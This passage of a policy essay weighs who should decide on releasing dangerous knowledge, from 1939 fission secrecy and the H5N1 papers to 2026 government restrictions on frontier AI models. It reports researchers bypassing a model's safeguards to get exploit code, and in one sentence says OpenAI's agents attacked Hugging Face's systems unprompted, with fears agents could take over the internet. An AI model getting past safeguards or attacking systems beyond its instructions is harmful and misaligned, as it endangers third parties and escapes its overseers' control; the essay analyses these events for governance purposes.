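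A group can also share a bias towards secrecy, perhaps because its members would lose their jobs for speaking out. Suppose each of five officials has a 70 percent chance of wrongly judging a beneficial disclosure to be harmful. A majority vote would then block it 84 percent of the time. If any one of them could disclose it alone, the chance that nobody did would be only 17 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the broader claim in its title and notes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

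Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have favoured Ellsberg. They also accept that the principle would make things worse in a group whose members are already too reluctant to act alone. Neither side has counted enough cases to settle whether acting alone usually does good. The case for a lone discloser is strongest when the group has something to gain from secrecy, as a government does when documents show that it is losing a war. The case is weaker for instructions for making a weapon, because a single mistake could be catastrophic and the other holders have less to gain from secrecy.

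### The failed agreement of 1939

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, saw that if the split released more neutrons, they could split more atoms in a chain reaction, perhaps in a bomb. He wanted to keep any evidence of this from Nazi Germany.

Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent and called it remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard and Fermi both thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely idea and Szilard by preparing for the worst.

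By mid-March both men's experiments had shown that splitting uranium releases neutrons. They sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review*, then met to discuss whether to hold them back. Fermi wanted to publish but accepted the wishes of the majority, much as someone following the principle of conformity would. But the majority in New York had no authority over Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, who had just published the same finding.

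Szilard had written to Joliot on 2 February to raise the idea of withholding results. As Weart (1976) explains in *Scientists with a secret*, the letter had little effect because Szilard promised in it to cable if the Americans agreed on anything, and for weeks no cable came. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard and did not mention secrecy. The French team assumed the idea had been dropped.

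Secrecy was still worthwhile because nobody had published how many neutrons each splitting nucleus releases, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted it could work.

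Joliot's team replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported on the Washington group's neutrons. Szilard answered that those neutrons were a harmless side effect. Joliot still chose to publish, and on 22 April *Nature* printed his team's estimate of three to four neutrons per split, which was higher than the true figure of about 2.5.

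Joliot wrote to Szilard on 19 April that he supported an agreement in principle, but that it had to include every laboratory capable of doing the work. He gave only two reasons for refusing: other people were studying the question, and the press had already explained what it meant for energy. Weart's account, which draws on the team's later recollections, adds several more. Joliot believed in open science, and the team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that only two refugees seemed to be promoting. They also feared losing credit and research money to whoever published first, and thought a bomb was many years away.

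Before the French published their first paper in March, only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment, but the French believed that scientists everywhere were working on the problem. Under the principle of conformity, a holder with many rivals should be more cautious, because somebody among them is likely to be too optimistic. But a holder who expects others to publish anyway sees less reason to wait, and the French reasoned this way.

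Giving the decision to one person helps only if that person has the facts. At Columbia, the choice fell to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, and he decided to publish. Szilard recalled that Pegram relied partly on Rabi's mistaken conclusion that the secret was out. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew about the results, but Szilard had told this physicist in confidence.

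Weart calls the outcome disastrous. The French estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Germany soon wrote to their government about it. But George Thomson wrote to his government in Britain too, so the paper also alerted Germany's future enemies. It is hard to say whether the publication did more harm than good.

### The voluntary censorship of 1940

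Szilard kept trying to restrict publication after the war began. In February 1940 he sent *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a nuclear reactor and asked the editor to delay printing it. He also used the paper to press the American government, which had done very little about uranium. Albert Einstein passed on the message that the paper would appear unless somebody delayed it. In April an admiral suggested that the physicists set up whatever censorship they thought necessary, because the government would not do it.

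That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard proposed keeping the measurement secret, but Pegram asked him to withhold it, and he did. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war, so withholding a single result can matter even when most of the science is public.

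In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, without noticing the connection with fission. Louis Turner at Princeton had just predicted the later steps in a paper that Szilard persuaded him to hold back. Neither a vote nor a higher bar for release helps when holders don't realise that their result is dangerous, but a reviewer who knows about related work, such as Turner's, might notice.

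The Berkeley paper drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then used his place on a National Research Council committee to write to journal editors. He proposed that they send him all papers on fission before publication. His committee would release the harmless ones and circulate the rest to a few researchers. Within weeks this arrangement covered all American research on fission.

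The war was one reason Breit's plan worked when the plan of 1939 had not. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier. It also helped that Breit had an official position and that a few editors controlled nearly everything American physicists published. Breit addressed the fear of losing credit by promising to publish the papers eventually with their original dates.

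*Physical Review* published many of the withheld papers in April 1946, including the discovery of plutonium. According to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024), the editor first gave the president of the American Physical Society a chance to stop them. The president took three weeks to reply, agreed that more delay would hold back research, and suggested asking a former head of wartime declassification, who suggested asking another official. Each additional person consulted might have blocked the papers, which the editor thought added nothing to the Smyth Report.

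### How Georgy Flyorov read the silence

The censorship hid the results but not the fact that physicists had stopped publishing. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" of American scientific journals and noted that *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one.

According to Linda Hall Library, Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, noticed in 1942 that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published anything on fission for two years. He concluded that those countries were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

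The letter probably mattered less than the story suggests. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. By October 1941, Soviet spies had obtained a British report on the military use of atomic energy, according to Дьяков and Гуревич's (2013) history of the institute where Flyorov had worked, *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*. Serious work on a Soviet bomb began only in the spring of 1943.

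Even so, Flyorov guessed correctly without help from spies. Holders who agree to stop publishing can make such a guess harder by stopping before the subject attracts much attention, or by continuing to publish harmless work on it.

### When the holders are competing companies

The model assumes that everyone wants what is best for all. But a company also earns money from a release and may lose customers if a rival goes first, so it has a reason to read uncertain evidence favourably. If this raised every company's estimate by half a standard deviation, a company with a 5 percent chance of misjudging a harmful release would then have a 13 percent chance. With five such companies, the chance that at least one releases would rise from 23 to 49 percent. The companies can't remove this bias by comparing estimates, because they all share it, so they need a judge who doesn't profit from the release.

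Companies are also harder to compensate for waiting. Breit could protect a physicist's claim to a discovery by recording the date, and Szilard suggested extra pay for young researchers who held back their work. Nobody can similarly compensate a company whose customers have moved to a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld their cryptographic methods in December 2026, but neither had to give up a product to do so.

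Antitrust law may also prevent rival companies from agreeing to delay their products. A court could see such an agreement as an illegal limit on competition, even if its aim is safety. Sharing the results of safety tests carries less legal risk than agreeing on release dates. Each company can also adopt stricter standards on its own, but the most cautious companies then lose the most business.

Joliot's condition that an agreement include every capable laboratory is just as hard to meet now. An agreement among American companies in the summer of 2026 would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. A law could impose one decision on every company in a country and avoid the antitrust problem, but other governments would still make their own choices.

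## What powers governments have to stop or delay release

A government needs legal power, technical competence and legitimacy to make one decision for every company in its territory. Legal power means that it can punish anyone who disobeys. Technical competence means that it can tell a dangerous capability from a harmless one. Legitimacy means that people who dislike the decision still have good reason to accept it, because officials followed known rules, explained themselves and allowed an appeal. Governments often have one of these without the others.

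### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 two research teams made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. About 600 people were known to have caught H5N1 from birds, and more than half had died. The researchers wanted to show that the virus could become a pandemic threat and to help health officials recognise the warning signs. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

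The US government, which had helped pay for the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. In December 2011 it announced that the board had advised publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The board could not enforce its advice. The research was not classified, and a presidential directive from 1985 made classification the normal way to restrict federally funded basic science. The journals were willing to hold back the details if the government found a way to share them with scientists and health officials who needed them.

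Nobody set up such a system. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people, including both lead researchers, journal editors and representatives of countries that had supplied the viruses. They preferred full publication after a delay to partial publication, partly because there was no practical way to share the details selectively. Critics objected that flu researchers dominated the meeting.

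At the end of March the US board reversed its advice after reading revised papers and hearing a classified briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's.

The Dutch government had a legal tool the American board lacked. It told Fouchier that sending his methods to a foreign journal was an export that required a licence under European rules on technology with military uses. Fouchier threatened to publish without a licence, then applied for one under protest and received it in late April. Kawaoka's paper came out on 2 May and Fouchier's on 22 June, six months after the board's first advice became public. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013. An appeals court annulled that ruling in 2015 because Fouchier already had his licence, so it did not settle whether the rules covered such research.

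Governments and scientists used the delay mostly to write rules. Flu researchers paused this type of experiment in January 2012 while governments reviewed laboratory safety. The pause was initially set for 60 days but lasted a year. The United States introduced a policy for spotting federally funded research that could be misused. The authors explained the risks and benefits more clearly. These steps improved oversight of later research, but they did little to protect anyone from the virus described in the papers.

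The American board had expertise but no legal power, and its members split their vote even though they had all the details. Its legitimacy was also limited, because it was advising on a worldwide danger and the countries where people were dying of H5N1 had no seat on it. The WHO meeting partly corrected this.

### How US law restrains private disclosure

American courts rarely let the government block publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court allowed newspapers to keep printing the Pentagon Papers because the government had not justified a ban. But Congress has made exceptions for some technical information.

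Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency thinks that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year and officials can renew it. An inventor who breaks it can be imprisoned for up to two years. Several thousand such orders are in force, but they apply only to people who seek patents, so an AI company that keeps its training methods as trade secrets isn't subject to them.

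Officials have also misused this power. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device he had designed in ordinary university research. His university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months.

The US Atomic Energy Act restricts all information about the design of nuclear weapons, even what someone works out alone from public sources, unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". No similar law covers AI models or pathogens.

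The main test of this doctrine came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public material and interviews. The government sued, and on 9 March federal judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication. On 26 March, after a hearing, he extended the ban. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", while wrongly blocking it would only restrict the magazine's freedom to publish.

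During the appeal, a researcher named Charles Hansen described much the same design in a letter to a senator, and copies went to several newspapers. A paper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine published Morland's article in November.

The government had expert witnesses who understood the physics, and it had legal power over the magazine. The magazine got a public hearing, although it could not see all of the evidence. The ban still lasted only about six months, because it did not stop others from working out the secret and publishing it. The appeals court never decided whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional when applied to a private citizen's own work.

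### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected defenders. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access either model.

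Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut down both models worldwide that evening. Its other models stayed available.

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) is based on a copy of the letter, in which Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

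The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it.

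If Anthropic's tests were fair, attackers who wanted to use Fable 5 this way lost almost nothing when it was shut down. But a successful bypass can be worrying even if its first results are harmless, because someone may extend it to more dangerous tasks. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials had a broader concern.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the day of the order, said that recalling models over such a narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials did the same to every developer. The company still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

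Accounts differ on whether the government had objected earlier. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) reports that an official told Axios that Anthropic had declined a request to pause the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Both accounts may be right if different offices gave different answers, but then the company could not have known which answer counted.

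On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. By then the first defenders had been without the model for two weeks. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day, after being unavailable for 19 days.

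Anthropic used the time to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. It also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a bypass is. The scale is based on how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. If officials and companies had already agreed on such a scale, they could have argued about the Amazon report's score before anyone shut down a model.

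### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that certain exports need a licence. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains, the department often uses such letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. It had never used one this broadly. Mayer Brown, a law firm, identifies several weaknesses in the legal case:

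- The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if they don't receive the software's code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have this power.
- The rules cover technology that people need to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not identify any such item.
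- The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreign person in the world.

The letter also relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) whether the department had followed that law's requirements for public notice and consultation with other agencies. They also asked whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

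S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. So the government had people who could judge the model, but it is unclear how much their findings influenced the order. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

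An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, so the courts may never decide whether it was lawful.

The order also looked unfair to many people because the government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to bar their use for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Some observers saw the June order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its models were. The government had published no criteria, so nobody could check whether it would have sent the same letter to another company with the same flaw.

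### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

Less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

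*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the limited release began on 26 June with about 20 organisations. OpenAI sent names to the government, and officials gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but said it should not become the default, because it kept the best tools from many users, including cyber defenders.

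CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company permission for the release. A White House official disputed this, saying that no such permission "is required or granted".

Legally, the official had a point, since the government had issued no order and OpenAI could have refused. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, which had reportedly turned down a similar request. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". When a company knows the government could use such tools, a request works much like an order, except that the company has no formal decision to challenge in court.

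The 13-day delay was a very short head start for defenders. If defenders again need 63 days on average and attackers need six months, Commey's formula gives a typical defender only an 18 percent chance of finishing first within that time. The delay made more sense as time for testing.

### The rules in December 2026

No federal law in the United States requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model. The main federal policy, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the NSA uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify.

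This order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement, but it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore still send another letter like the one to Anthropic. The order's wording is narrower than the bar on compulsory licensing that the White House official cited when defending the GPT-5.6 arrangement.

Officials showed invited companies the finished framework in August but did not let them photograph it. On 4 August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models and does not clearly define which ones. During the 30-day review, the developer must also limit its own employees' access, which would restrict the private use that critics of long internal deployment worry about. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that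 the framework was still unpublished.

California and New York have their own laws on frontier models (Pillsbury, 2026). California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law requires developers to get approval before release.

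The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. They must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who breach these duties up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

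Since 2023, China has required many companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer a generative AI service to the public there, so officials can block domestic launches. The assessment focuses on political content, discrimination and privacy, so a model can pass it and still be dangerous as a hacking tool. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China.

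| Place | Before release | Power to stop a release | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Voluntary testing | No general power; export controls of doubtful reach | Outside the voluntary framework |
| California | Published safety framework and report | None; fines for breaking the duties | Covered |
| European Union | Notification, testing and risk reduction | No prior approval; the Commission can restrict or recall a model | Covered if the model has systemic risk |
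| China | Assessment and registration of public services | Officials can refuse registration | No specific approval for publishing weights abroad |

American senators have considered giving the government a clearer power to block AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that a draft bill would let officials block certain models but let developers appeal to a federal court. In mid-September, the bill's text was not public, and negotiators had not agreed how strong the power should be.

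### Should a government decide?

A government can know things that no single company does. Competing developers may not show each other their unreleased models, but CAISI can test all of them, and intelligence agencies may know how close foreign attackers are to having a substitute. In December 2026 the NSA used what AI companies had told it about weak cryptography to warn the operators of classified networks. A company that found such a flaw would not know which of those networks used the affected cryptography.

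But officials have their own interests. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, and early access to a hacking model helps it do both. The executive order lets the government have a model for up to 30 days before other defenders. In the earlier example, where defenders finish three months before attackers get the capability, a 30-day wait would cut that lead to about two months. The government could avoid this delay by letting hospitals and software makers start at the same time as its own testers.

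Elected governments are also more accountable than companies, at least in principle. Voters can remove them, legislators can question officials and courts can overturn their decisions. These checks depend on people knowing what the government did. In the bird flu case, the public could follow the board's advice and its reversal, but the order against Anthropic was a private letter, and the framework that followed is secret. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), participating developers can do little to challenge a decision that their model is covered, because the record is classified and there is no defined standard.

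Secrecy makes favouritism easier too. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which "trusted partners" would get early access to the most powerful models. Approving customers one by one lets officials decide which businesses get the best tools first, even if they mean to consider only security. Small companies that were not invited to the August briefing may not take part at all. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The government could keep its hacking tests classified and still publish its criteria for choosing partners and a process for appeals.

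Governments can act fast when officials use existing powers and consult few people. The order against Anthropic came only three days after the release. The bird flu review involved much wider consultation and took months. The *Progressive* case suggests a way to combine speed with a fair process. The judge stopped publication at once, then held a hearing 17 days later before extending the ban. A law could similarly let officials pause a release for a couple of weeks, with the pause ending automatically unless they convince a court to extend it.

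The best argument for government authority is that it can bind competitors. Suppose five American companies and one foreign company could each release a dangerous model, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly doing so. The chance that at least one does is 26 percent. If the US government decides for all five American companies and also has a 5 percent chance of wrongly allowing release, the chance falls to 10 percent.

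This works less well if the foreign company is more willing to take risks. If it has a 40 percent chance of releasing the model, American control lowers the total risk only from 54 to 43 percent. The voluntary framework has no power over such a company. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. The framework also leaves out American open-weight models, so it covers only releases that a developer can still reverse.

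The European Union has somewhat more influence abroad, because foreign developers that break its rules can face fines or lose European customers. That threat is useful mainly before a developer publishes a model's weights, since a recall order cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

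## Whether restraint is politically achievable in the time available

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, where no American law could stop it. A limit that also covers companies like Moonshot needs an agreement between governments. People often dismiss such an agreement on the grounds that the political will doesn't exist. The table divides political will into five conditions because it is too vague to assess as a single thing.

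| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Leaders and the public see the danger | Will they accept costs to avoid it, and does their concern outlast the latest incident? |
| Few actors have to agree | How many could build the capability while the limit is in force? |
| Others can detect cheating | Does the forbidden work need anything large, rare or visible? |
| Restraint costs each actor less than racing | What does each expect to lose by waiting, and what by racing? |
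| There is enough time | Would the limit take effect before the capability spreads? |

The conditions affect one another. If cheating is easy to detect, for example, waiting is less risky, because a rival can't get far ahead in secret.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US government set up a committee on the international control of atomic energy, led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. A group of consultants under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted its proposal, which the committee completed in March (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

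The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants, rather than rely on inspectors alone. A plant that enriches uranium can supply a power station or a bomb, so inspectors at a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended. Under the proposal, any national enrichment plant would break the agreement, whatever its stated purpose. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment, so it could not work without the Soviet Union.

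Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, made it tougher. Violators would face swift punishment, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," Baruch told the UN's atomic energy commission on 14 June (quoted in Williams 2005). A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban and destroy atomic bombs first and work out controls afterwards. The talks had failed by the end of the year.

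Three of the five conditions held, at least for a while. Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger, only two governments really had to agree, and they had time, since the first Soviet test was still three years away.

Detecting cheating was possible in theory, but it meant letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union, one of the most closed countries in the world. The biggest obstacle was that either plan would have left one side exposed during the transition. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have given up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building any.

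Historians disagree about whether a better offer could have succeeded. In *The Winning Weapon*, Gregg Herken emphasises how much American leaders valued their monopoly and how long they expected it to last. Holloway argues that Stalin wanted a Soviet bomb whatever the Americans offered. Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. If so, leaving out Baruch's changes would not have saved it. They also found that some support for international control was cynical, and that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had. An official proposal is weak evidence of political will, because a government may propose something it expects its rival to refuse.

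### The Asilomar conference of 1975

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

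About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They continued to rule out a few experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

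All five conditions held reasonably well. The people who raised the alarm were the ones who would have to stop work. Few laboratories had the technique, and most American ones depended on public grants that they could lose. Scientists wanted to publish their results, which made it hard to benefit from a forbidden experiment. The pause delayed each laboratory by only months, and its competitors were waiting too. The conference took place seven months after the letter, before the technique had spread widely.

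People still argue about what Asilomar achieved. The feared accidents never happened, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. Some of the scientists decided they had overreacted. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the organisers kept the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes, and that this helped scientists keep control of the rules.

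The Asilomar conference left out weapons, which turned out to matter because Soviet scientists attended while their government was starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons. An agreement among university researchers could neither stop nor detect this programme. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that a profession can restrain itself for a short time, but not that rival states can.

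Berg himself wrote in 2008 that such an agreement would be harder to repeat, because many biologists now worked for companies. In AI, companies do most of the leading work.

### Pacing and the six-week delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems without anyone telling them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet, but thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

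The essay proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

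"Pacing" is much weaker than a pause. In the November sequel, Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so great. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and impose the waiting period on using new models for AI research. It would also let the government block a company from training or using a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

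Anthropic also announced a delay of its own, which Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights better. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident prompted the delay, and six weeks is "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

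The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the figure is slightly higher. The estimate is so low because Anthropic's staff can still improve training methods and existing models during the six weeks, then use what they learned when pretraining starts.

A six-week delay is a real commercial sacrifice for a company with a lead of only a few months, but it gives the world very little extra time. To postpone dangerous capabilities for longer, the company would also have to slow its research, which would be a much larger sacrifice.

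### Promises that companies can withdraw

Nine months before this delay, Anthropic had removed its unilateral commitments to pause from its safety policy. It argued that stopping alone would do little good if less careful developers carried on. Critics brought this up again in November, in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

The November delay shows that a company can hold back without having promised to. But competitors can't rely on a delay that Anthropic can end whenever it likes, so the delay gives them little reason to slow down too. The old promise was only somewhat better, since Anthropic was able to withdraw it.

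In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord sets out four levels of checks on a company, including outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board. The accord leaves companies to police themselves. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

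Moonshot limited the hacking ability of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro without signing any agreement to do so. According to Constantin's report on the model, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have made.

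Moonshot, a Chinese company trying to catch up, accepted a worse score for its model to reduce misuse. This is useful evidence that followers don't always take every advantage they can get. But the drop in score was small, and the model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Moonshot then published the weights, so anyone with suitable data and computers can try to train the missing skills back in. Keeping the model hosted would have been a much stronger form of restraint, but Moonshot would have given up more, because it competes by being open.

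### Governments and public opinion

International declarations in 2026 were no stronger. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

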